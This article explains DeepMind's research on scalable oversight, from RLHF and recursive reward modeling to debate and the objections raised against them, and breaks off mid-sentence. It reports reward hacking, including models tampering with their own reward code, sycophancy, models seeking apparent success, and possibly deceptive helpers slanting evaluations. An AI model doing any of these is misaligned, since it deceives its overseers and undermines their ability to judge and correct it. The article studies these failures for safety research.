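# DeepMind's research on overseeing advanced AI, from recursive reward modeling to amplified oversight

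## Background: training AI on human judgement

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. In 2018, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, proposed that AI systems should help people do the checking, and their successors still work on versions of that idea. Suppose a company asks an AI system to draft a supply agreement and receives 3,000 pages. Skimming the draft would not show whether it is good, because small errors in a contract can be expensive. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses legal drafting as its motivating case and points to companies and governments that lost millions over misplaced commas. At two minutes a page, a lawyer would need 100 hours to read the draft, and developers who want to train a system to write good contracts need thousands of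 drafts judged.

### Reinforcement learning and the missing score

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, illustrates reinforcement learning with a thermostat that has to learn to keep a room at 70°F. The thermostat measures the current temperature and can turn the heater on or off. It earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target, and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater at random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many rounds, the actions that led to reward become more frequent, until its policy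 is to turn the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. The thermostat learns this rule without anyone writing it down, but a person still has to specify the reward.

A thermostat's reward can be written in one line of code, and games are nearly as easy because Atari games have a score and a match of Go has a winner. But Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) observed in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that most work people would like to hand to a machine, such as answering emails, writing software or running a business, has no such built-in measure. Success depends on what the user wants, which the user may be unable to spell out. An engineer can try to write a substitute formula. For a robot that scrambles eggs, the formula would have to turn sensor readings into a measure of how well the eggs are coming along, and it is far from obvious how to do this. A robot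 trained on a rough approximation often satisfies the formula but cooks the eggs badly.

### Learning the score from comparisons

The egg example comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a collaboration between DeepMind and the AI company OpenAI. The paper's solution was to learn the reward from people. A person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by scoring behaviour, and the agent trains on the scores. The agent keeps acting while people compare new clips and the reward model adjusts to the new comparisons.

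A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, connects scores with choices. If R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards that the model assigns to clips A and B, then the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

The predicted chance that a rater will choose A is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A is ahead by one point, and 95% when A is ahead by three. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict who will win. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because human raters make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

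The method worked well on simulated robots. On eight standard tasks, agents that learned from 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, agents made substantial progress on most of the seven games, but they never beat the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. Teaching a simulated hopping robot to do a backflip best shows the point of the method. No ready-made score for backflips existed, and a person could hardly have demonstrated one with the robot's body. The researchers taught it in under an hour with 900 comparisons, by judging which attempts looked more like a backflip. One of the two assumptions behind DeepMind's 2018 proposal is that many tasks are, like this one, easier to evaluate than to perform.

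All this was practical because the average comparison took only three to five seconds. Comparing two 3,000-page contracts at the reading pace above would take 200 hours, so a single lawyer working full-time would need roughly 550 years to make 5,500 such comparisons.

### RLHF and RLAIF

When applied to language models, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert describes three steps. First, developers take a model that can only continue text and train it on examples of good answers until it responds to questions. Next, people compare different answers to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model on those comparisons. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

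The terms from the thermostat example apply here with some changes. The prompt is the situation, and the entire answer usually counts as a single action with a single reward. Our 3,000-page contract would therefore receive a single number, with no indication of which clause was at fault. Developers also subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those it had at the start of this stage of training, a distance usually measured by KL divergence. They do this because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a model that optimises hard against it may end up producing nonsense with a high score.

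In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge replaces the human judges. The AI company Anthropic introduced the term in its work on Constitutional AI, where a model used written principles to choose between pairs of answers. Developers can train a reward model on the AI's choices, as they do with human choices, or use the judge's verdict directly as the reward. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied the second approach in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

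AI feedback is attractive largely because it is cheaper than human feedback. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and an AI comparison less than a cent. His rule of thumb on quality is that human feedback has high noise and low bias, while AI feedback has low noise and high bias. For instance, language models tend to prefer their own answers to those of other models. Bias is more dangerous in training because random errors largely cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but a model can discover and exploit a mistake that the judge makes every time.

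### Two ways for training to fail

Reward hacking, or specification gaming, occurs when an agent gains a high reward by exploiting errors in the reward signal instead of doing the task well. Christiano and colleagues saw it in the video game Pong when they collected all their comparisons at the beginning of training. The reward model had captured only part of the game, and agents sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score any, which led to endless rallies. Leike and colleagues reproduce a related experiment in which researchers froze a reward model and trained a new agent on it. The score the reward model gave the agent kept rising while its actual game score collapsed.

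Fresh feedback helps in cases like these, because when people see the endless rally and prefer something else, the reward model changes accordingly. But this works only if people notice that something is wrong, which is easy with Pong and much harder with text. In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's model GPT-4o made it extremely sycophantic, so that it told users what they wanted to hear. When one user reported feeling like both "god" and a "prophet", the model responded with praise. Lambert explains that training can reinforce such behaviour when the comparisons give too much weight to being supportive and too little to being accurate. A contract could go wrong in the same way, with clauses that look sound to a reader in a hurry. Kenton and colleagues note that the problem gets worse when the judge is less capable than the model it judges.

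Training can also fail when all the feedback is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind paper, describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. It earned a positive reward for each correct visit and a negative one for each mistake. During training, it learned to follow an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that bot too and accumulated penalties, even though it could observe them. The reward had no error to exploit, but following the expert had earned the same reward during training as visiting the spheres in the right order, so the difference between the two goals appeared only when the situation changed.

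Goal misgeneralisation means competently pursuing an unintended goal in new situations even though the training feedback was correct. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which they count as an ordinary failure to generalise. Skilfully following the wrong guide was worse than getting stuck, because an agent that does nothing collects no penalties. Language models can also misgeneralise goals. The researchers showed Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues about arithmetic expressions with two unknown values, in which the computer first asked for those values. Gopher then asked "What's 6?" when given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns.

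The two failures call for different remedies. More accurate scores would not have helped the agent with the spheres, because its scores were already accurate. More varied training can help. In another of the 2022 experiments, an agent collected apples while monsters chased it, and could pick up shields for protection. Agents trained on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always around, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps had also experienced periods without monsters, and they switched to apples.

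Google DeepMind's later plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), follows this division. It proposes amplified oversight, in which AI helps people judge an AI's output, to improve the quality of feedback, and what it calls robust training to improve behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Recursive reward modeling and debate, the two methods on which DeepMind's researchers have mainly relied, address the first problem, and solving it would not solve the second. The two kinds of failure can also combine. The plan cites an experiment in which models that had learned minor reward hacks, such as flattery, occasionally went on to tamper with the code that computed their own reward.

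### Easy to solve, easy to check

The claim that judging is easier than doing has a precise counterpart in computational complexity theory, which sorts problems into classes by how much time and memory it takes to solve them as the input grows. Three of these classes recur in the theory of oversight.

P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. This means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. An example is whether a road map has a route between two cities shorter than a given distance.

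NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one that quickly. Leike and colleagues give the example of finding a round trip that passes through every city on a map exactly once. For 20 cities there are about 60 quadrillion candidate trips, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Checking a trip only requires following it and ticking off the cities. Everything in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that NP is larger, which would mean that some solutions are easier to check than to find, but nobody has proved it.

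PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A typical example is deciding who wins a long game under perfect play, such as Go with a limit on the number of turns. A program can explore the lines of play one at a time. There are exponentially many, but the program only needs to store the current one and can reuse the memory for the next. Showing someone the winning first move does little to prove that it wins, because the move has to work against every possible reply.

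In *AI safety via debate* (2018), written at OpenAI, Irving, Christiano and Amodei matched these classes to ways of training AI. If people can produce the right answers themselves, they can teach by example, which corresponds to P. If they can only recognise a good answer, as with the backflip, they can still teach by reward, which corresponds to NP. Debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other before a judge, would in theory let the judge settle problems in PSPACE. They present this as an analogy, since people are not algorithms and trained models do not debate perfectly.

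The analogy also leaves out how much human time checking takes. Our contract is easy to check by the standard of NP, because reading time grows only in proportion to length, but 100 hours per draft is still too much. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore count human judgements separately from computing time.

### Timeline

- 2018: Leike and colleagues at DeepMind propose recursive reward modeling, in which each AI system helps people evaluate the next.
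- 2023: DeepMind and Google Brain, Google's other AI research group, merge to form Google DeepMind. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, debate needs very few human judgements.
- 2024: Google DeepMind researchers test debate between models without training them for it, with mixed results.
- 2025: Shah and colleagues make amplified oversight the first step of Google DeepMind's plan against misaligned AI, meaning AI that knowingly causes harm its developers did not intend.
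- 2026: Kenton and colleagues train a model through debate on mathematics problems and find less reward hacking than under ordinary RLAIF.

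## Recursive reward modeling, the 2018 proposal

Learning from comparisons works as long as people can tell which of two results is better. In November 2018 Leike and colleagues proposed a way to extend it to results that people cannot judge unaided. People would first train AI systems on tasks they can judge, then use those systems to help them judge harder ones.

The 2018 proposal addressed the problem of how developers can create agents that do what the user intends. In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), Leike explained the difficulty with two examples. An agent that OpenAI had trained on a boat-racing game never finished the race, and instead earned points by circling in a lagoon where the buoys that gave points kept reappearing. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo turned a game against the champion Lee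 Sedol in its favor with its 37th move, which no human would have played. Both behaviors were surprising, but only AlphaGo's was welcome, and an agent can tell good surprises from bad ones only if it has learned what the user wants.

### Aims and limits

Leike and colleagues wanted a solution that was scalable, economical and pragmatic. To be scalable, it had to keep working for agents that outperform people across many domains. It had to be economical because developers will be tempted to build unaligned agents if aligned ones cost more or perform worse. To be pragmatic, it had to align agents in practice, even if some safety problems remained unsolved. The researchers aimed for a "minimal viable product" and compared this to physics, which is understood well enough to fly to the moon even though gravity hasn't been unified with the other forces.

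The 2018 proposal's standard of trust was that developers should be able to say with confidence that new systems are more aligned than current ones. This standard is relative, so a new system could meet it and still be more dangerous than its predecessor because it can do more. Leike later adopted a stricter standard. In his 2022 essay *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, written after he moved to OpenAI, he put the burden on developers to show that each new system is sufficiently aligned.

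The 2018 paper explicitly cautions that success is not guaranteed and that readers should not treat the proposal as a plan that will produce aligned agents if followed. It sets out the research questions whose answers would show whether reward modeling can scale.

Leike and colleagues also consider only one agent and one user. They leave aside whose preferences an agent should follow, how to weigh different users' preferences against each other, and when an agent should disobey. They regard these questions as important but argue that their method would work with any answer, given enough feedback.

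Some readers doubted that the problem could be divided this way. When Vika (2018) announced the proposal on the online forum LessWrong in *New safety research agenda*, Wei Dai pointed out in a comment that human judgement is reliable only in a limited range of circumstances. A capable AI could change a user's surroundings so much that the user's approval no longer means anything. Leike replied that DeepMind was thinking about this, but that the paper concentrated on one agent and one user because he and his colleagues thought that case was the hardest technical part. Dai answered that even with a single user, it is hard to define an aligned agent without knowing what it should do where the user's judgement is unreliable.

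### Two assumptions

The first assumption is that a machine can learn the user's intentions accurately enough. Leike and colleagues find this plausible because most people manage to learn what others want, and because neural networks already learn concepts that nobody can define precisely. For example, a network can learn to tell cats from dogs from enough labelled photographs, without an engineer writing down the difference. They concede that such networks can fail on unfamiliar inputs or on inputs designed to fool them. They consider these failures relevant, but don't think they contradict the assumption.

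This assumption matters because the researchers hoped to use it to solve a whole class of safety problems. Agents might resist being switched off, cause damage unrelated to their task, or cheat when nobody is watching. Users want none of these things, so a reward model that fully captured their intentions would penalise them all, without researchers having to find a separate remedy for each.

In principle, a suitable reward always exists. To see why, let H be the set of all histories (complete records of what the agent observed and did) in which the agent behaves as it should. If H is not empty, define a reward that the agent receives every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H. An agent that maximises this reward perfectly will behave well. This argument is almost circular, because all of the difficulty lies in knowing H. Leike and colleagues offer it only as an existence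 proof. In practice, the reward model must be large enough to represent such a reward, learn it from a reasonable amount of data, and generalise correctly. The agent must then learn to do what the reward favours.

The second assumption is that, for many of the tasks people care about, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the behaviour that leads to it. "Easier" can mean requiring less labour or fewer insights, or it can have the formal meaning used in complexity theory. If the assumption holds, users can train agents to do things they could not do themselves, such as the backflip, whereas an agent that learns by imitation can at best match whoever it imitates. With reward modeling, the user judges the result, and the agent has to work out which of its many actions led to it.

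Leike and colleagues note an exception for tasks with very few possible outcomes, such as yes-or-no questions. Suppose a user asks whether a map has a round trip that passes through every city exactly once, and the agent answers "yes". The user cannot check this answer without solving the problem. They suggest asking for an explanation as well, because explanations are typically easier to evaluate than to produce. Here the agent would have to supply the trip, and the user could trace it on the map. This works less well if the answer is "no", because nobody knows how to give a short, checkable explanation for every map that has no such trip.

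Leike's 2022 essay adds further exceptions. Signing one's name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than recognising that encrypted data contains one. In a case closer to AI safety, a program may contain a hidden trap, so nobody dares to run it before reviewing it. Rewriting the program from scratch could be easier than finding the trap. Leike still thought that the principle holds very widely. For instance, buyers can compare smartphones without being able to build one. They do much worse with nutritional supplements, whose contents they cannot test without expensive laboratory equipment, and he noted that low-quality products often flood such markets.

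### How the recursion works

Some outcomes are too technical for the user to judge, such as a program in machine code. Others are too complex, like a company's entire computer network, or have effects that show only much later, like a new gene in an ecosystem. For such tasks Leike and colleagues propose the following procedure:

1. The user trains agent A1 by ordinary reward modeling, on a task whose results they can judge alone.
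2. The user trains agent A2 on a harder task. A1 helps the user evaluate what A2 produces, the user gives feedback, and a reward model learns from this feedback and supplies A2's reward.
3. The user trains A3 with help from A2, and so on. At step k, agent A(k−1) helps the user evaluate agent Ak.

A helper might supply background information, summarise large amounts of data, interpret the internals of the network of the agent being trained, or solve a smaller problem that the user has split off from the evaluation. The user still makes the final judgment. For the procedure to scale, the helper's task has to be simpler than the task of the agent being trained and belong to a narrower domain.

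Training the agents one after another is easier to explain, but Leike and colleagues suspect that training them all at once would work better in practice, because each helper would then train on the kind of material it will have to assess. The agents might be copies of a single network in different roles.

The proposal's main example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Judging it directly would be slow and expensive, since the user would have to read a whole novel to give one piece of feedback. The user therefore gets an assistant that summarises the plot, checks spelling and grammar, summarises how the characters develop and assesses the flow of the prose. Each of these tasks is simpler than writing the novel because it concerns a single aspect of the book and requires writing much less text. A plot summary, for example, follows a story that already exists and fills a page or two instead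 of several hundred. Most educated people could do all of these tasks, though few could write a good novel.

The assistant learns these tasks through reward modeling too. Grammar corrections are easy to judge, since the user can read two corrected versions of a paragraph and choose the better one. Plot summaries are harder, because seemingly only someone who has read the whole novel can tell whether one is faithful. Another level of recursion could help. A1 might learn to summarise single chapters, which the user has time to read. A2 might learn to turn chapter summaries into a summary of the book, which the user can compare with A1's summaries. Then A3 writes novels, and the user compares two of them by reading the reports on each and perhaps a few sample pages. A reward model learns to predict the user's choices and scores the many drafts the user never sees.

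The reports have to cover every important aspect of the outcome. Leike and colleagues warn that if the user neglects one, the new agent might push it in an arbitrary direction. For example, if no helper checked for originality, A3 could earn high marks by retelling an existing book. They suggest training one agent to propose a list of aspects and another to point out what is missing. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Leike said this was far in the future. For most tasks, he expected human experts to write the lists and the recursion to go perhaps three to five levels deep.

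The second example is an agent that runs experiments and writes a research paper. The helper checks whether the experiments were done correctly, whether the paper reports them accurately, and whether it is clear, interesting and new. The user needs only the answers to decide whether to approve the paper. Slides from Leike's talk *Scalable agent alignment* (2019) show this division of labour as a checklist with entries such as "Novel" and "Proofs correct".

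Peer review gives some idea of how much easier this kind of evaluation is. Leike's 2022 essay cites an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours, and four reviewers together spend about 12 hours on it. Committees nevertheless agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. Leike calls this rate incredibly high, but some of the agreement is due to chance. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree on about 62% of them. Agreement also does not show that the committees were right, and a flaw that most reviewers tend to overlook would increase agreement.

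In the 2019 interview, Leike used the design of a computer chip as an example of a task with more levels. Even an expert could not take in the complete plan of a large chip, but the user knows which properties matter, such as its speed and how hot it gets. One helper writes a report on the chip's thermal behaviour. If that report is also too difficult to judge, the user asks what a good thermal report should contain and trains further helpers to check those points. The user continues until a person can directly evaluate every task at the bottom. Training then starts with those tasks and moves up. Because nobody could consult this whole tree of people and agents each time the chip designer tries something, a single model learns to predict the tree's evaluation and provides the reward.

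Leike and colleagues compare the arrangement to a company in which managers only have to evaluate the people who report to them, with help from other teams. A company of competent people can solve problems that none of them could solve or even evaluate alone. In this company, the user is present at every level, teaching employees their jobs, teaching managers how to evaluate, and instructing the chief executive. But as the hierarchy grows, the user does a smaller share of the evaluation and leaves more of the details to agents they have come to trust.

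At the end of 2019 recursive reward modeling was still, in Leike's words, "only in the idea stage". Few tasks were suitable for testing it, because a task had to be too hard for people to evaluate directly but easy enough for the AI systems of the time. He considered chess with a novice as the judge, where a helper could colour the squares under attack to help the novice recognise checkmate. But he thought researchers could study the main difficulty, training on slightly faulty feedback, with simpler experiments.

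### The link to iterated amplification

One month before the DeepMind proposal, OpenAI researchers published a closely related idea called iterated amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018). A human expert breaks a question into smaller ones, copies of an AI agent answer them, and the expert combines the answers. The agent then learns to give the combined answer directly. As the agent improves, the expert and the new copies can answer harder questions, and the cycle repeats. The agent's answers are random at first, so the expert does all the work, but later the expert mainly coordinates the copies.

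Their example is a choice between two designs for a city's public transport. An unaided human may judge the designs poorly, and waiting to see how the system turns out takes about ten years. The expert could instead ask the copies about the usefulness, cost and risks of each design. A question about cost leads to further questions about construction, maintenance and disruption. The expert still has to decide how much each consideration matters, and they hope the agent learns these value judgements along with the facts. Splitting up the question does not have to be efficient, because the agent can still learn from a team of ten copies that does only 10% better than a single copy.

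Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested the method on five artificial tasks, such as finding the shortest path between two points in a network. A fixed program replaced the human expert. The agents learned almost as quickly as agents trained on the correct answers. They needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to break up a question, whereas ordinary training required tens of millions of correct answers. The results show that the cycle can be stable. As the researchers note, the results do not show whether people can break up realistic problems, because a program played the expert's role.

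Leike and colleagues describe recursive reward modeling as an instance of iterated amplification that uses reward modeling in place of imitation. Both methods team a person with existing AI systems to form a stronger supervisor, which is then used to train the next system. In the OpenAI experiments, the agent learned to reproduce the team's answers. In recursive reward modeling, the team only judges results, so the agent can find solutions that nobody on the team would have thought of. The user breaks the evaluation into parts, and the agent can do the task itself by any method. The two proposals are closest where Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei write that they suspected that in many important applications they would learn a reward from the team and train the agent to maximise it.

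Dai asked on LessWrong whether DeepMind was proposing anything new. Leike replied that his team had understood amplification to mean teaching a model to imitate an expert's reasoning steps, which is quite different from their proposal. In the paper's example, an expert asked how many pineapples there are in Denmark requests the population, the number of pineapples an average Dane eats in a year, and how long shops and households store them. Leike and colleagues expected this approach to produce agents that are easier to understand and trust, but perhaps not economically competitive. In the same discussion, Christiano described iterated amplification as a very general framework that combines a way to make an agent more capable with a way to train an efficient agent from the result. He wrote that recursive reward modeling fits this framework, though he believed DeepMind had arrived at the idea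 mostly independently.

### An analogy from logic

In plain reward modeling, the agent proposes a behaviour x and the user approves or rejects it. If φ(x) stands for "the user approves x", then the agent succeeds when it finds an example that makes this statement true:

there is an x such that φ(x)

If the user can judge in polynomial time, problems of this form make up the class NP. Adding a helper changes the statement. Agent A2 proposes x, agent A1 responds with y, and the user judges x in the light of y:

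there is an x such that, for every y, φ(x, y)

One LessWrong reader said it was not obvious why a helper should correspond to "for every". Leike answered with an example in which x is a plan and y is the greatest weakness the helper can find in it. The agent that made the plan wins if the plan passes despite this weakness; otherwise the helper wins. To be sure of winning, the first agent needs a plan that would survive every possible objection. The user does not have to check them all, because if the helper always finds a fatal objection when there is one, a plan that survives the helper's objection has no fatal flaw. For a 3,000-page contract, for example, the user would only have to read the most dangerous clause.

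Each further level of recursion adds another quantifier ("there is" or "for every"), and the two kinds alternate. Every fixed number of alternations corresponds to a class between NP and PSPACE, and if the number can grow with the size of the problem, the class is PSPACE. Irving and colleagues introduced this analogy for debate.

Leike and colleagues see support for their second assumption in the common belief that P and NP differ, though a difference would not show that writing novels or running companies is easier to check than to do. They also observe that practically every statement mathematicians care about consists of a finite number of alternating quantifiers followed by a simple condition. "There are infinitely many primes", for example, means that for every number there is a larger one that is prime. They take this to suggest that recursive reward modeling could cover a very general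 range of tasks. However, mathematical statements can range over infinitely many numbers, and no computer can play all the corresponding games perfectly. Similarly, Christiano called the analogy loose because real agents do not find the best action at each step. The analogy also suits a helper that looks for weaknesses better than one that summarises a plot.

### The induction argument

To prove a statement about all natural numbers by induction, mathematicians show that it is true for 1 and that if it is true for any number, it is also true for the next. Leike and colleagues suggest that a similar argument could show that every agent in the hierarchy is aligned, provided that reward modeling yields aligned agents and the accumulation of errors is limited.

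The argument begins with A1, which is aligned because the user can judge its work without help and reward modeling turns sound feedback into an aligned agent. If A(k−1) is aligned, its help is honest and useful, so the user can judge Ak correctly, and reward modeling makes Ak aligned as well. The second condition is necessary because no real agent is perfectly aligned. A helper that is slightly wrong gives the user slightly wrong information, and the next agent learns from the resulting feedback. Errors can therefore pass from one agent to the next, which does not happen in mathematical induction.

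Leike and colleagues left open whether such mistakes would grow from level to level or whether training could reduce them, for instance by using several helpers at once or by training agents to look for each other's errors. A year later Leike said that his team had done little work on the question because they first had to find out how well reward modeling works without recursion, since a recursive system built from unreliable parts could not work. By 2022 he had a more modest goal for the method, writing that it would not scale indefinitely and did not need to, as long as it scaled far enough for people to supervise AI systems that do alignment research.

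### Five challenges

The first condition of the induction argument, that reward modeling yields aligned agents, was far from certain in 2018. Leike and colleagues list five challenges, each of which could prevent reward modeling from scaling, and ten approaches that might help. Several of the approaches address more than one challenge.

With unlimited data, a large enough model could learn the correct reward, but the cost of human labeling limits how much feedback it gets. One remedy is to use existing films and books, which contain a great deal of information about what people want. The researchers estimate that the feature-length films in the Internet Movie Database total about 500,000 hours. Describing them all would cost around $50 million, assuming ten hours of work per hour of film and pay of $10 an hour.

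The distribution of the feedback matters as well as its quantity. A reward model is reliable only in situations that resemble its training data, but it also has to score situations the agent has never visited, so that the agent will explore the promising ones and avoid the harmful ones. If the reward model could estimate its own uncertainty, the agent could ask a person or act cautiously when the uncertainty was high. The methods of the time did not produce good enough estimates for unfamiliar inputs.

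Leike and colleagues call reward hacking possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling. Their main remedy is fresh feedback during training, as with the endless rallies in Pong. They treat an agent's interference with the machinery that computes its reward as a separate problem. In Super Mario World, for example, a player can run arbitrary code from inside the game, and in theory an agent could use this to give itself a higher score. A more accurate reward model would not prevent that. Developers would need more secure software and hardware, or agents that use their present reward model to evaluate a plan's future consequences. Such agents would gain nothing from changing their reward later.

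Unacceptable outcomes are those that an agent must never cause, even once, such as a robot injuring someone or an assistant sending an inappropriate email, so the agent can't safely learn to avoid them by trial and error. The proposed remedy is to learn constraints that block certain actions altogether. A large penalty is less safe, because an agent may incur it if it expects a larger reward afterwards. But someone has to know which actions could lead to disaster, and in complicated domains people might need help identifying them, possibly from agents trained by recursive reward modeling.

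The reward-result gap is the difference between the reward model and the reward that the agent's behaviour suggests it is pursuing. Even with a correct reward, an agent may behave badly because it explored too little or because training stalled. One example would be the agent that followed the wrong guide through the coloured spheres. One remedy is adversarial training, in which other agents search for situations that lead to failure, and the user reviews these failures and adds them to the training data. Leike and colleagues warn that this could require more feedback than is feasible to collect, which is the first challenge again.

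Even if all this succeeded, developers would still need evidence that a particular agent is aligned. The researchers hoped for "safety certificates" that could convince an outsider, such as a score on a secret test or a proof that a computer can check. They expected separating reward from behaviour to help, because developers can test a reward model on its own to see what the agent is trying to achieve. They also suggested dividing the agent into two parts, one that writes a plan in plain language and one that carries it out, so that a person could read and approve the plan first.

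## Objections to recursive reward modeling

The induction argument for recursive reward modeling has five premises: the first agent is aligned; each helper has a simpler task than the agent it helps to judge; dividing the evaluation leaves nothing out; errors do not grow from level to level; and an agent trained on a good reward becomes aligned. If a premise fails at some level, the argument no longer covers the agents above it.

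Hubinger (2020) assessed recursive reward modeling in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. He was then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit independent of DeepMind. For each proposal, he asked whether people would like an AI that really pursued the training objective (outer alignment) and whether training would produce such an AI (inner alignment). He also asked whether developers could afford the training and whether the resulting AI would be useful enough to compete.

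Hubinger called the outer alignment of recursive reward modeling "a very open question". He assessed it by imagining training carried to its theoretical limit. If agents learn by imitating people, the limit is an enormous tree of people answering each other's questions. Those people might make mistakes, but their behaviour is at least familiar. The tree for recursive reward modeling also contains models that maximise learned rewards. Hubinger found it hard to picture clearly what such a tree would do, and thought some of its models could be deceptive.

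### The first agent

Experience with recent models gives some reason to doubt that the first agent would be aligned, though this looks like the safest premise because the user can judge that agent's work without help. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that try to appear to have performed well, possibly at the expense of other objectives, and tentatively calls this "apparent-success-seeking". A helper with this tendency would be worse than an incompetent one. It could write a smooth plot summary that hid its misunderstanding of a chapter, and the user would then judge the novel based on that summary.

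People also misjudge work that is well within their abilities. Shah and colleagues note that reward models tend to favour long answers. Raters who are tired or don't much care may treat longer answers as better, and the agent then learns to be long-winded.

The best reply is that the first agent can be very narrow, such as one that only corrects grammar, so the user can fully check any of its outputs. Hubinger discusses a non-recursive form of reward modeling in which the agent also learns to stop when a situation differs too much from its training, while people inspect the internals of both the agent and the reward model. Shah and colleagues add that developers could try to model raters' biases and correct for them. But a narrower first agent gives the user less help with the next one, so the hierarchy needs more levels to reach the same task, and each level can introduce errors.

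### Simpler tasks for the helpers

Some parts of judging a novel, such as checking its spelling, are simpler than writing it. But the whole job may not break up into simple tasks, because the knowledge needed for a good judgement may have to be in one person's head. For example, when a business owner asks a lawyer to draw up a contract, the owner knows the business and the lawyer knows the law. An owner with legal training might well produce a better contract than the two of them together, because the lawyer can't tell which facts about the business matter and the owner doesn't know which ones to mention.

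The research organisation Ought tried dividing intellectual work among people. Participants took turns on programming puzzles, and each had a few minutes and the earlier participants' notes. They mostly failed to build on each other's progress. They spent their time catching up on the notes or repeating earlier work, and sometimes one person ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle alone.

Objections of this kind are usually aimed at iterated amplification, where a person splits up the question itself. They apply only partly to recursive reward modeling, because it splits up the work of evaluating the contract but not the work of writing it. But the user still has to combine reports from helpers that each looked at one aspect.

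*Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) raises a related worry about amplification, that people will struggle to keep breaking up tasks as the tasks become more complex. In recursive reward modeling the user gives feedback at every level, so the paper is wrong to state that the method removes people from the loop entirely after the first iteration.

One defence of the method is that AI helpers differ from employees and from Ought's volunteers. A company must teach its procedures to each new employee, whereas developers can train one model in an elaborate way of working and copy it thousands of times. The copies also need not compete for promotion, though Hubinger thinks they could "jockey for control" of the tree if they care about the final result and not only their own part of it. For instance, a summariser that preferred a certain kind of novel could slant its summaries to favour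 it. Such behaviour would damage performance as well as alignment.

A task that looks simple to a person may be hard for a machine, and Shah and colleagues observe that the intermediate tasks in amplified oversight can be harder for current AI systems. For example, a model might write fluent fiction but be poor at noticing that a character is in two places at once. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) also points out that many recursive methods can break an easy problem into intractable parts.

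### Aspects that nobody checks

The novel-writing example shows how an evaluation can miss something even if every helper does its job. Suppose one agent summarises chapters and another combines the summaries. In chapter 3 a character leaves a ring on a table, and the chapter summary reasonably omits it because nothing in that chapter makes it important. In chapter 30 the ring turns out to explain a murder. The book summary agrees with all the chapter summaries, but the user can't tell from it whether the author prepared the ending. Evaluating a contract clause by clause can likewise miss a contradiction between two clauses that are each sound on their own.

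Leike and colleagues hoped that one agent could propose how to divide an evaluation and another could point out omissions. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) identifies an obstacle to training agents to do this: rewarding them for solving subtasks doesn't show whether those were the right subtasks to create. The researchers added a separate reward for the choice of subtasks. This reward made little difference when the subtasks were nearly independent, but it helped when they depended on each other, as chapters 3 and 30 of a novel do. The result is encouraging, but the researchers also had a reward for the overall task, and recursive reward modeling is meant for tasks that lack one.

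They also warn about using one network in several roles, which the 2018 proposal allows. If the same network writes the grading criteria and does the work, training can adapt the criteria and the work to each other, so that scores rise without the work improving. Similarly, if an agent fails to ask about originality, a critic that is a copy of it may not correct the omission.

Leike and colleagues also suggested a method that does not depend on the critic: the user could judge a proposed division by what happens later in the real world. A publisher could release a few of the novels, find out what readers complain about, and add the missing aspects to the list. If an evaluation of a new gene had missed something, this method would be a much slower and riskier way to find out, because the gene's effects on an ecosystem might take years to appear and be impossible to reverse.

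### Whether errors grow

A small model, invented here for illustration and not taken from any of the papers, shows why the fourth premise matters so much. Let e(k) be the share of agent Ak's work that is faulty, and suppose that

e(k) = a·e(k−1) + b, with e(0) = 0

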